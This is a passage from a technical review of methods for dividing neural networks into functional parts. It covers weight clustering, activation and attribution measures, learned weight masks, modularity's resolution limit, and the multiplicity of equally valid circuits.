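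A statistically significant difference can still be small. ResNet-50's n-cut is about 60 standard deviations below the average of its shuffled copies, but the difference is only half a percentage point. The gap spans so many standard deviations because the copies' n-cuts are almost identical. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut in the table, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its architecture. Shuffling keeps that architecture, and the shuffled copies have n-cuts nearly as low.

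Some networks were less clusterable than their copies. The 30 per cent for the shuffled VGGs may not be strong evidence of parts in random networks, because the average counts every cluster equally and a few small groups of nearly disconnected neurons can lower it. Filan and colleagues found such groups in some MLPs trained with a penalty on large weights, and retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. The number of clusters also affects the result. With 2 clusters, none of 40 pruned MLPs was more clusterable than all its copies, but nearly all of them were with 4, 7 or 10.

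Filan and colleagues also tested where the clusters come from. In one task, the network receives two images side by side and must add their class numbers, keeping only the last digit. This should favour processing each half separately. With handwritten digits, the pruned networks beat their copies on the n-cut by 0.72 when the two images were independent and by 0.11 when they always showed the same digit. With clothing, the gap was 0.41 for independent images and 0.35 for matching ones, so the evidence that clusters come from separate processing is uneven.

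Another experiment counts against the idea that clusters specialise in kinds of input. Networks that learned both to read digits and to count vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks that learned only one of these tasks. If the idea were right, they should have been more clusterable than either.

Clusters also appeared when the task had no subtasks. Ten MLPs memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random noise, and all ten were more clusterable than their copies. Networks that failed to learn a larger set of random images were not more clusterable than their copies. Clusterability therefore seems to accompany learning, but a cluster need not correspond to any subtask a person could name.

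### Whether clusterable weights mean simpler computation

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) applied the same clustering to the MLPs of DeiT-III, a vision transformer. The *modularity gap*, which is the n-cut of shuffled copies minus that of the real network, rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 after pruning 70 per cent of the weights and 1.03 after pruning 90 per cent. The gap at 70 per cent was 0.33 against a stricter control, which shuffles only the surviving weights among the surviving positions. Most of the added structure therefore came from which weights the pruning removed.

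To test whether pruning had also simplified the model's decisions, Zhang searched for a small circuit for each of 100 image classes. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decisions about its class while every unit outside the circuit was held at its average activation. Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their models equally well, because a less faithful circuit can be smaller. In the original model, circuits contained 15.0 per cent of the units on average. In the pruned models, circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, and they shared about as many units with one another, or more, relative to their size. They contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

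Golechha and colleagues tried a more direct approach, first measuring C in ordinary networks. For a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into two clusters, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, C was 0.60 for two clusters, but 0.24 for four and 0.12 for eight, both slightly below chance.

These figures suggest heavily entangled clusters, but they are hard to interpret. K-means can produce clusters of unequal size, and a random division that puts 72 per cent of the neurons on each side of the matrix into one cluster would also score 0.6. Also, the published algorithm clusters the input and output neurons separately and lists no step for pairing the two sets of clusters. Without such a step, C could be near chance even for a matrix with clear blocks.

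Golechha and colleagues then fixed the clusters in advance, usually four of equal size, and rewarded the network during training for a high C. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, C in Pythia-70m was 0.98 for two clusters and 0.97 for four. Squaring the weights makes the separation look cleaner than it is. At a C of 0.98 with two equal clusters, a typical crossing weight is still about 13 per cent as large as a typical weight inside a cluster. Each matrix also has its own clusters, so signals can mix at the next matrix unless its input clusters match the previous matrix's output clusters.

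The training did shrink circuits in the CIFAR-10 network. Golechha and colleagues removed connections that didn't contribute to recognising a class, and found that the remaining circuits had 61 per cent more parameters on average in an ordinary network than in a clustered one. The penalty itself cannot account for this, because it acts on too few connections. They count 1,024 out of 271,424 parameters. Four equal clusters in a 64-by-64 layer would have 3,072 connections between them, but that is still only about 1 per cent of the parameters.

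This result does not necessarily conflict with Zhang's. Golechha and colleagues trained a small CNN to be separable and counted parameters, while Zhang pruned a transformer and counted units. Only Zhang compared circuits that reproduced the model equally faithfully.

Smaller circuits did not bring more specialisation. In the clustered CNN, one cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but groups of neurons in the ordinary network also favoured particular classes. In Gemma, a language model from Google, clusters hardly specialised in types of chemistry question with or without the penalty, and the clustered model performed worse. Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked at the wrong level of detail, so clusters might still specialise in some other set of tasks.

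### One function, many graphs

A more basic problem is that networks that compute the same function can have different graphs. In the two-neuron linear network from the previous section, each input originally reaches one neuron through a weight of 1, so C is 1.0. After the rotation, all four incoming weights have size 1/√2. Each squared weight is 0.5 and two of the four lie inside clusters, so C falls to 0.5, the value expected by chance. Over the whole network, Q falls from 0.5 to 0 and the n-cut rises from 0 to 1, although every output is the same.

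An elementwise nonlinearity rules out such rotations, but not in a transformer's residual stream. The residual stream's coordinates are the input neurons when computing C for the first matrix of an MLP.

In ReLU networks, the rescaling from the previous section causes a further problem, because it changes a neuron's edge weights but not the network's function. Suppose a neuron receives a weight of 1 from cluster A and sends a weight of 2 to cluster B, so it looks closer to B. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing one by 10 changes them to 10 and 0.2, which makes the neuron look closer to A.

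Training a network with a reward for clusterability could raise its score through this rescaling alone, without making the network more modular. To prevent this, Filan and colleagues rescaled each hidden neuron after every training step so that its incoming weights and *bias* (a constant that the neuron adds to its sum) had a combined length of √2. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* similarly rescales each neuron's incoming weights to a length of 1 before clustering.

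Normalising makes the neuron's assignment consistent, but the assignment still depends on the convention used. In the example, if the incoming weight is set to 1, the outgoing weight is 2 and the neuron belongs with B, but if the outgoing weight is set to 1, the incoming weight is 2 and the neuron belongs with A. Under the √2 rule, without a bias, both weights are √2, so the neuron is connected equally strongly to both clusters.

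The graphs also leave out biases, which can determine whether a connection has any effect. Suppose a ReLU neuron has ten incoming weights of 1, inputs between 0 and 1, and a bias of −20. Its weighted sum plus bias never exceeds −10, so its activation is always zero, but all its edges still count at full strength in the graph.

Taking absolute values also discards the signs of the weights. If two neurons always have the same activation and connect to a third with weights of +3 and −3, their effects cancel, but the graph still has two strong edges. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* keeps the signs. Its version of Q scores a division higher when positive connections inside clusters are stronger than expected, and lower when negative ones are. This suits networks where inhibition runs mainly between parts, but it would penalise a part whose neurons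 work by inhibiting one another.

### Strong borders without specialisation

Even an accurate graph of a network's connections may not show which part performs which function. The two-digit experiment tests this on a network where the boundary between the parts is known in advance. In the version published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained probes to read each digit from each half, removed one half at a time, and checked how much a half's activity changed when only one digit changed.

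All three measures rose sharply only near the maximum Q. Specialisation was still weak at a Q of 0.4, where each half had 69 of the 625 possible connections to the other, enough to share much more than the one bit the task requires.

Factors other than wiring also affected specialisation. When the two digits were often the same, the halves specialised less, because knowing one digit already revealed much about the other. When both halves saw both digits, the size of each half mattered most, and specialisation appeared once a half had too few neurons to recognise both digits by itself. Two networks with the same Q can therefore differ in how specialised their halves are.

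Specialisation also changed while a network was running. In networks with separate inputs and a shared output, specialisation dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate over many connections. With noisy inputs, it kept falling as they exchanged more information. A single score computed from fixed weights cannot show these changes.

The clusters that Filan and colleagues found have much weaker borders than these. In their pruned digit networks with dropout, about 30 per cent of connection strength stays inside a cluster. If the 12 clusters had equal volumes, random wiring would put 8 per cent there, so Q would be about 0.22, against a maximum of 0.92. The comparison is rough, because the networks and tasks differ and Béna and Goodman count connections ignoring their strength. But if Béna and Goodman's result applies to these networks at all, borders this weak are poor evidence that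 the clusters have separate functions.

Béna and Goodman used small networks and simple tasks, and they note that Q may not be the best measure of structure. They examined only the two built-in halves, so they could also have missed specialised groups of neurons that span both. A division based on weights would miss such groups too, which is another reason not to rely on weights alone.

### Where weights are still useful

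Dividing a network by its weights is still a reasonable first step. Computing C for a given division takes a single pass through the weight matrix, although finding the eigenvectors for spectral clustering can take a lot of computation in a large network. The method uses no inputs, so an unrepresentative test set cannot affect the result. The clusters can then be candidates for ablation, which takes far less computation than ablating arbitrary groups of neurons to find a part.

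The scores are also useful for comparing networks with the same architecture, as long as each comparison includes shuffled copies and reports the size of the difference. For pruned networks, at least one control should keep the zeros in place, since Zhang's gap shrank from 0.54 to 0.33 under that control. Clustering a ReLU network twice, once with normalised incoming weights and once with normalised outgoing weights, is worthwhile because a neuron that changes cluster between the two runs doesn't clearly belong to either cluster.

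Weights are most informative when many of them are exactly zero. Rescaling a neuron cannot make a zero weight nonzero, so if no edge directly connects two clusters, that remains true however the neurons are rescaled. Any path between the clusters must then run through other parts of the network, where a researcher can look for it.

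## Dividing the network by what its units do

Weights determine where signals can travel, but not which signals the network sends on real inputs. To find out, researchers run the network and group units that respond to the same inputs, affect the same outputs or matter for the same task. They can also learn which weights a task needs. These methods can divide the same network in different ways because each defines a unit's function differently.

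### Responses and effects

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared grouping by response with grouping by effect. Both start with a similarity score for every pair of units in a layer. The simplest response-based score is the absolute covariance over K inputs,

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1),

where hᵢ(xₖ) is the activation of unit i on input k and h̄ᵢ is its average. The score is high when two units rise and fall together, or when one rises as the other falls. A second response-based score uses gradients, and is high when small changes to the same pixels would move both units.

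The corresponding effect-based score is

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ)| / K,

where yₒ is one of the network's outputs. Two units score high if nudging either one would shift the same outputs. Another effect-based score averages ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the network's error. It measures how far one unit's effect on the error depends on the other unit's activity.

The remaining steps are the same for every score. Lange and colleagues optionally divide each score by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), so that a few highly variable units do not dominate. They then treat the scores as edge strengths and search for the partition with the highest Newman's Q. The search also determines the number of groups, which was rarely more than six for a layer of 64 units.

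A layer's units can divide perfectly into groups both by response and by effect, even though the groups differ. Suppose units 1 and 2 both carry a signal a, and units 3 and 4 both carry an independent signal b. Units 1 and 3 feed the first output, a + b, and units 2 and 4 feed the second, a − b. Covariance gives the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while effects on the output give {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Q is 0.5 for both divisions, the maximum for two groups.

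Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to read handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached 80 per cent accuracy. The response-based scores largely agreed with one another on which units belong together, as did the effect-based scores, but the two families agreed little with each other. The same split appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly. Much of the agreement among effect-based scores existed before training, so that agreement is weak evidence that a network has learned to divide into parts.

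They had expected dropout to lower Q, but it raised Q more than penalties on large weights did, while the number of groups barely changed. They attribute this to dropout turning units into near-copies of one another. A higher Q can therefore mean more redundancy rather than a clearer division of labour. This may also explain why Filan and colleagues found more clusterable weights in networks trained with dropout.

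These were small networks, and reading digits may have no natural subtasks. Later studies of language models often use a single score that counts a unit only if it both responds to the relevant difference in the input and influences the answer.

### Importance for a task

*Activation patching* measures such a unit's importance directly. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". The researcher then copies one neuron's activation from one run into the other, recomputes the later layers, and records the change in M, the gap between the model's scores for "are" and "is". This requires a separate run for every neuron and every pair of prompts.

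*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once. If zᵢ is the neuron's activation on the original prompt and zᵢ′ its activation on the alternative, the estimate is

scoreᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂M/∂zᵢ.

According to *AtP* (2024), scoring every unit on a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Each score is the product of two factors. The first is large if the neuron distinguishes "keys" from "key", and the second is large if M is sensitive to the neuron. The researcher sums the scores over many pairs, keeps the highest-ranked neurons for each task, and compares the sets. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* did this for 46 tasks.

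The formula assumes that M changes linearly with the neuron's activation. Suppose instead that M = z², with z = 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the alternative. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient is 2z, so the estimate is 2 × 6 = 12 if the researcher takes the gradient on the original prompt and 2 × 2 = 4 on the alternative. Whether a neuron is selected could therefore depend on which prompt the researcher uses for the gradient.

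Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as ½δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In the example, this term is ½ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4, which corrects the estimate from 4 to exactly 8. Most of the error comes from nonlinearities in later layers rather than the neuron's own. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, the two were almost uncorrelated, and a correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse. Computing the ½δᵀHδ correction takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. Dividing the size of this correction by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

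Comparisons with activation patching show that these errors matter. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored connections instead of neurons and found only a weak correlation between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the measured effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots.

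However, the errors may be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in GPT-2, an older language model. It therefore makes sense to shortlist units by attribution, then patch the shortlisted units and those just below the cut one by one.

### Masks that keep only what a task needs

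In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) divided networks by individual weights. They argue that two functions can share a neuron while using different incoming weights, in which case the neuron only passes signals along.

Their method freezes a trained network and gives each weight wᵢ an adjustable number lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. At each step the method draws bᵢ, which is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, and runs the network with weights wᵢbᵢ. Training then adjusts only the lᵢ, to minimise

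L_task + α Σᵢ lᵢ.

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, and the first counteracts this for weights that matter to the task. A random draw has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation to it. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability exceeds 0.5. The mask either keeps a weight unchanged or removes it, because a mask that could rescale weights might change the function that the network computes.

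Csordás and colleagues measured the overlap between two masks in two ways. *Intersection over union* divides the number of shared weights by the number used by either task, and *intersection over minimum* divides it by the number in the smaller mask. The two measures can differ widely when one task uses many more weights than the other. In a network trained to add and multiply, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If multiplication used all of addition's weights, intersection over union would be 1/3.8, or about 0.26, while intersection over minimum would be 1. The actual masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the middle, which suggests some specialisation.

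Another experiment tested whether a network reuses weights when it has to do the same thing twice. The network received two pairs of two-digit numbers through separate inputs and had to give the last two digits of each sum at separate outputs. One adder could have served both pairs, especially in the version that processed them one at a time, but the two masks shared few weights. Csordás and colleagues then removed every weight in the first pair's mask:

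| Network | Accuracy on first pair | Accuracy on second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward (no recurrence) | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM (a type of recurrent network) | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. Removing the second pair's weights had the reverse effect, so this is a double dissociation between two parts that do the same job. Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks share weights between tasks mainly when the tasks use the same inputs and outputs, not because the tasks are similar. A part found for one task may therefore work only on data from one source, with a second copy of the same function elsewhere in the network.

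Choosing which weights to keep is also a form of training, so learning a mask could create a subnetwork that doesn't work as a unit in the full network. Learning masks on a network with random weights would show how often this happens. The removal test above is stronger evidence than the mask alone, because no one trained the remaining weights to do the second sum without the first.

Later work on language models supports part of this conclusion. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons in six models by the size of their contributions on different kinds of text. For the same subject, the top neurons for multiple-choice questions and for other text overlapped by 35 per cent on average, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for two samples with the same subject and format, so the form of the task matters. Across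 all pairs of text groups, the average overlap was about 17 per cent, so the subject matters too. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* also reports shared neurons for arithmetic in different formats. Both studies compare neurons, so they don't show whether the tasks share weights.

### Finding groups without naming tasks

Attribution and masks require someone to name the tasks first. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead search for groups of neurons and groups of texts at the same time. They record activity in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. Each entry is the average size of the neuron's activation over the text's tokens, rescaled so that 1 means one standard deviation above that neuron's average.

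A module consists of a set of neurons U and a set of texts S, and every neuron and every text must belong to exactly one module. The method maximises ξ × B. Here ξ is the average entry over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module, and B, which rewards balanced modules, is

B = K / Σₖ (1 / (|Uₖ||Sₖ|)),

where K is now the number of modules. Two modules with 100 neuron–text pairs each give a B of 100, but modules with 190 and 10 pairs give only 19. Without B, the search could produce one huge module and several tiny ones.

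The search starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest ξ × B, then does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes module. Yu and colleagues applied it to three Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 5 to 20 modules.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, a module labelled "Algorithmic Programming" at K = 10 was replaced at K = 20 by more specialised ones, including "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming". "Writing" was replaced by creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues call this a hierarchy, but the labels come from another language model's summaries of the texts that activated each module most, so similar labels do not show that the neurons are nested. One could test for nesting by counting how many neurons in the two programming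 modules were also in the original one.

The other evidence is limited. A heatmap for the largest model shows high activity where neurons and texts belong to the same module and low activity elsewhere, but the search maximised this pattern. A test on 1,400 new texts is more informative. A simple classifier used only each module's average activity to identify which of seven categories a text came from. With 10 modules in the largest model, it was right 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent by chance, so the modules do carry information about new texts.

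But modules from a version of k-means achieved 73.4 per cent, so the special objective added only two points. All the comparison methods were clustering algorithms, so the results don't show how well arbitrary groups of neurons would do. Going from 15 to 20 modules slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy, from 82.4 to 81.8 per cent. The test could not confirm the finer split either, because it counted all writing as one category. Yu and colleagues also kept only texts that fitted a single category, which makes separation look easier than it would on mixed text.

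Yu and colleagues' modules group units that respond similarly, but Lange and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that those units also have similar effects. Yu and colleagues report no ablation, so it remains unknown whether removing the programming module would harm programming and spare writing.

### Tasks and contrast inputs

Whether a neuron looks specific to one task depends on the other tasks in the study. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) selected the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for each of seven tasks. In two of its models, at least 5 per cent of the selected neurons were common to the tasks. The study obtained task-specific sets by removing the neurons that all seven tasks shared from each set. An eighth task might use some of the remaining neurons. Removing shared neurons before comparing the sets also removes part of the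 evidence against separation.

The choice of prompt pairs matters just as much for attribution. A neuron that detects that a verb should come next is equally active after "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Its activation difference, and therefore its score, is zero, even if the model could not produce any verb without it. Attribution with such similar prompts isolates the computation of interest but misses general-purpose neurons that many tasks may share. Adding a second contrast, such as a prompt that calls for a noun, would reveal some of them.

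### How a strict cut hides shared units

Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons whose effects on each task add up. 100 neurons each score 10 on task A and 0 on task B, and another 100 have the reverse scores. A further 5,000 score 1 on both tasks, and the rest score 0 on both.

The top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task are the 100 specialised for it, so the two sets don't overlap. But each set contributes only 1,000 of the 6,000 points its task relies on, and the shared neurons contribute the other 5,000, or 83 per cent. With a cut at 5.1 per cent, each set contains its 100 specialised neurons and all 5,000 shared ones, and the overlap rises from 0 to 98 per cent.

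Ablation might not reveal the problem. Removing A's top 100 neurons takes away a sixth of A's total score and leaves B unharmed, and removing B's top 100 does the reverse. This is a double dissociation between two small sets of neurons, but it doesn't show that the tasks use separate parts of the network. It helps to report what share of the total score each set captures, and to repeat the comparison at several cuts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which used a cut of 0.1 per cent, reports the same pattern at cuts from 0.05 to 5 per cent.

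Zhou and colleagues measured how much the cut matters in real models. In their mixture-of-experts models, a *router* chooses the sub-networks, or experts, for each token. They score a neuron by multiplying its activation by the router's weight for its expert and by the length of the vector it writes, then combining the results over all tokens. Averaged over the six models, the overlaps were:

| Share of neurons selected | Same text group, new sample | Different text groups | Chance |
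|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56.8% | 10.1% | 1% |
| 3.125% | 63.1% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| 6.25% | 66.8% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| 12.5% | 71.3% | 26.5% | 12.5% |

At the strictest cut, the sets for two groups share about 10 per cent of their neurons, which is ten times the overlap expected by chance. At the loosest cut they share more, but only about twice the chance level. The sets for two samples of text from the same group share only 57 per cent of their neurons at the 1 per cent cut, so that is the realistic ceiling for overlap between groups. Overlap was higher within groups than between them in every model at every cut, so a strict threshold cannot explain all the specialisation that Zhou and colleagues found.

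### Units that belong to several parts

Sun and Guyon distinguish a hard division, in which each unit belongs to one part, from a soft one, in which parts may overlap. Yu and colleagues chose a hard division to identify each neuron's main function, so their modules could not overlap, regardless of the model. Zhou and colleagues let a neuron belong to several sets. At the 6.25 per cent cut, only 28 to 40 per cent of a set's neurons, depending on the model, belonged to no other set. Part of this sharing arises because some of the nine text groups cover the same subject in two formats. Even so, a hard division would have to assign most of a set's neurons to one group and ignore their role in another.

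Sun and Guyon cite an argument that no clustering method is best for every purpose, so anyone judging a clustering has to consider its use. A hard division may be good enough for mapping the model's main functions, but it is risky for an engineer who wants to delete one ability, because it hides the neurons whose removal would damage other abilities. A soft division, or a separate part for shared units, shows those neurons.

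## Checking that the division is not one of many equally good ones

A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not the network has any. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that some methods keep splitting a graph until they reach the requested number of groups, even if those groups reflect nothing real. Newman's Q doesn't fully guard against this. It subtracts the share of connections that random wiring would put inside groups, so a random division scores about zero. But an algorithm searches an enormous number of divisions for the best one, and network scientists have worked out how misleading that one can be.

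### High scores in random graphs

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) calculates the highest Q to expect in a graph where every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. If there are 200 nodes and the chance is 0.02, each node has about four links, and a random division into seven equal groups puts about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 links inside each group by luck, which gives a Q of about 0.49. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) gives 0.3 to 0.4 as the level above which Q usually indicates real groups, so a graph without any groups can exceed that level.

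Chance raises Q less in dense graphs than in sparse ones. In large random graphs, the best Q is proportional to the average number of links per node raised to the power −2/3, so deleting 90 per cent of the links at random would multiply it by about 4.6. The formula leaves out layers and weights, so it can't give an exact figure for a neural network, but it suggests that pruning could raise Q even if the pruning revealed no structure.

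### When the wrong division wins

Fortunato and Barthélemy's best-known example is a ring of 30 cliques. A clique is a group in which every node links to every other. Each clique here has five nodes and ten internal links, and a single link joins it to the next one, which makes 330 links in total. The obvious division has 30 groups, but merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs scores higher:

Q(separate) = 300/330 − 30 × (1/30)² = 0.909 − 0.033 = 0.876

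Q(pairs) = 315/330 − 15 × (1/15)² = 0.955 − 0.067 = 0.888

Merging two neighbouring cliques raises Q because random wiring would put only 0.73 links between them, fewer than the one real link. The expected number shrinks as the graph grows, and for cliques of five, merging raises Q once the ring has more than 22 cliques. This effect is called the resolution limit. In a graph with L links, maximizing Q can merge two groups that have a single link between them and one link each to the rest of the graph if each group has fewer than √(L/2) internal links. This threshold is 12.8 in the ring, and each clique has 10 internal links. Groups with many outside links can be merged at much larger sizes.

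Not every network has this problem. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) keep the total weight leaving each clique the same but spread it evenly over all the other cliques. In the ring of 30, each pair would then share a weight of about 0.07, well below 0.73, so merging cliques would never raise modularity. An unpruned neural network, with its many weak connections, is probably closer to this version, and a heavily pruned one to the ring.

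One remedy is a *resolution parameter*, which multiplies the expected share of connections so that Q favours smaller or larger groups. However, *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) found that often no value of the parameter recovered the groups built into its test graphs. *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* (2011) adds that finer resolution makes the groups less stable. Fortunato and Barthélemy suggest looking inside each group for further divisions. In the ring, clustering each pair of cliques by itself separates them.

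### Near-ties

There are two ways to pair neighbouring cliques in a ring of 30, since clique 1 can go with clique 2 or with clique 30. Both pairings have a Q of 0.888, the highest possible, but an algorithm returns only one of them.

Good and colleagues show that such alternatives become more numerous as a network becomes more modular. Merging two of k equal groups lowers the modularity score Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the 20 groups form a chain, there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to keep or merge neighbours. Many of these are poor divisions (putting everything into one group scores 0), but merging one, two or three separate pairs of neighbours gives 852 alternatives within about 0.015 of the original score. Groups with more connections between them can combine in more ways, so a dense weighted network may have more near-ties even if it avoids the resolution limit.

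The differences between these alternatives matter because they can involve the largest groups. Good and colleagues tested this on the metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, which has 482 nodes. They collected many high-scoring divisions and measured how much they differed, then kept the nine largest groups in each, merged the rest and measured again. The average difference fell by only 0.05 per cent, so almost all the disagreement was about the largest groups. They also warn against comparing Q between networks, because its maximum tends to rise with network size and the number of groups.

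### No best algorithm and no answer key

A better algorithm cannot remove this ambiguity in general. In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) prove that different processes, each with its own true groups, can produce the same network, so the links alone cannot determine which groups are the true ones. They also prove that every method is equally accurate when averaged over all possible problems. That average includes many problems nobody would face, so one method can still be better for a particular kind of network if its assumptions fit.

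Researchers often check a division against outside labels. A standard test case is a karate club of 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. The factions divide the friendship network well, but under one common model, a division into leaders and followers fits better. An algorithm that finds leaders and followers would fail a test against the factions even though it made no mistake.

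Peel and colleagues give four possible reasons for a mismatch between the labels and the groups an algorithm finds: the labels are irrelevant to the network, the labels and groups reflect different aspects of it, the network has no groups, or the algorithm did badly. The same reasons could explain Golechha and colleagues' finding that clusters in Gemma hardly specialised in types of chemistry question.

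### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits raise the same problem, and in a tiny network researchers can check every candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 reproduced the full network's answers perfectly. For each of the 85, they listed the logic gates its neurons could be computing and found an average of 536 interpretations consistent with the neurons' activations.

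They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Neurons counted as a match only if swapping in their activations from another input always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not remove the problem.

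These counts may exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count separately. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit could easily match it by chance. But the problem also appeared in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 in three small models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could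 each change it alone. A researcher who found only one of these subsets might wrongly treat it as the place where the model takes that step.

Different circuits can also be interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a text, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In the four largest of five models, the connections that recurred for most kinds of token were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The tests also detected real differences in small transformers that used separate components for two different rules.

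Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports the opposite for one task in GPT-2 small. Mahale combined published settings for finding circuits, and 7,561 of the resulting analyses produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections, and a chance-corrected measure of whether they behaved alike was only 0.015 out of 1. The most common description placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers.

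Some of this disagreement comes from differences in size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and circuits at those two extremes can overlap by at most 0.1 per cent. But even among circuits of the same size, 27 per cent of pairs differed on whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers.

These two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the search method the same, while Mahale also varied what counts as a good circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) suggests both inputs and methods matter. A revised search method was at least as stable as the standard one when the researchers resampled the data, but different sentence templates activated different circuits.

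### Whether several answers are a problem

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that having several valid explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and questions whether a network has one true decomposition. On this view, different divisions can suit different purposes, much as the karate club can be divided by faction or by leadership.

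This position is reasonable, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which also favours judging explanations by their usefulness, warns that two descriptions that predict equally well on the tested inputs can diverge on new data. Two divisions may also give different lists of units to delete when an engineer wants to remove an ability. To show that the choice is harmless, the engineer would have to try both deletions and get the same result. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends describing the whole set of equivalent solutions, which here means reporting what all the good divisions have in common.

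### Choosing a null model

The first check is a comparison with a null model, and the right one depends on the claim:

| Null model | What it means if the real network scores no better |
|---|---|
| The same weights in shuffled positions | The arrangement of the weights gives no evidence of parts |
| An untrained network with the same architecture | The parts may come from the architecture or the inputs, not from learning |
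| The same activations after a random rotation | Neurons are no better as units than arbitrary directions |
| A random set of units of the same size | Nothing distinguishes the chosen set |

Passing one of these comparisons doesn't guarantee passing another. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model needed this nearly constant signal, but these tests gave no evidence that it carried information about any particular city.

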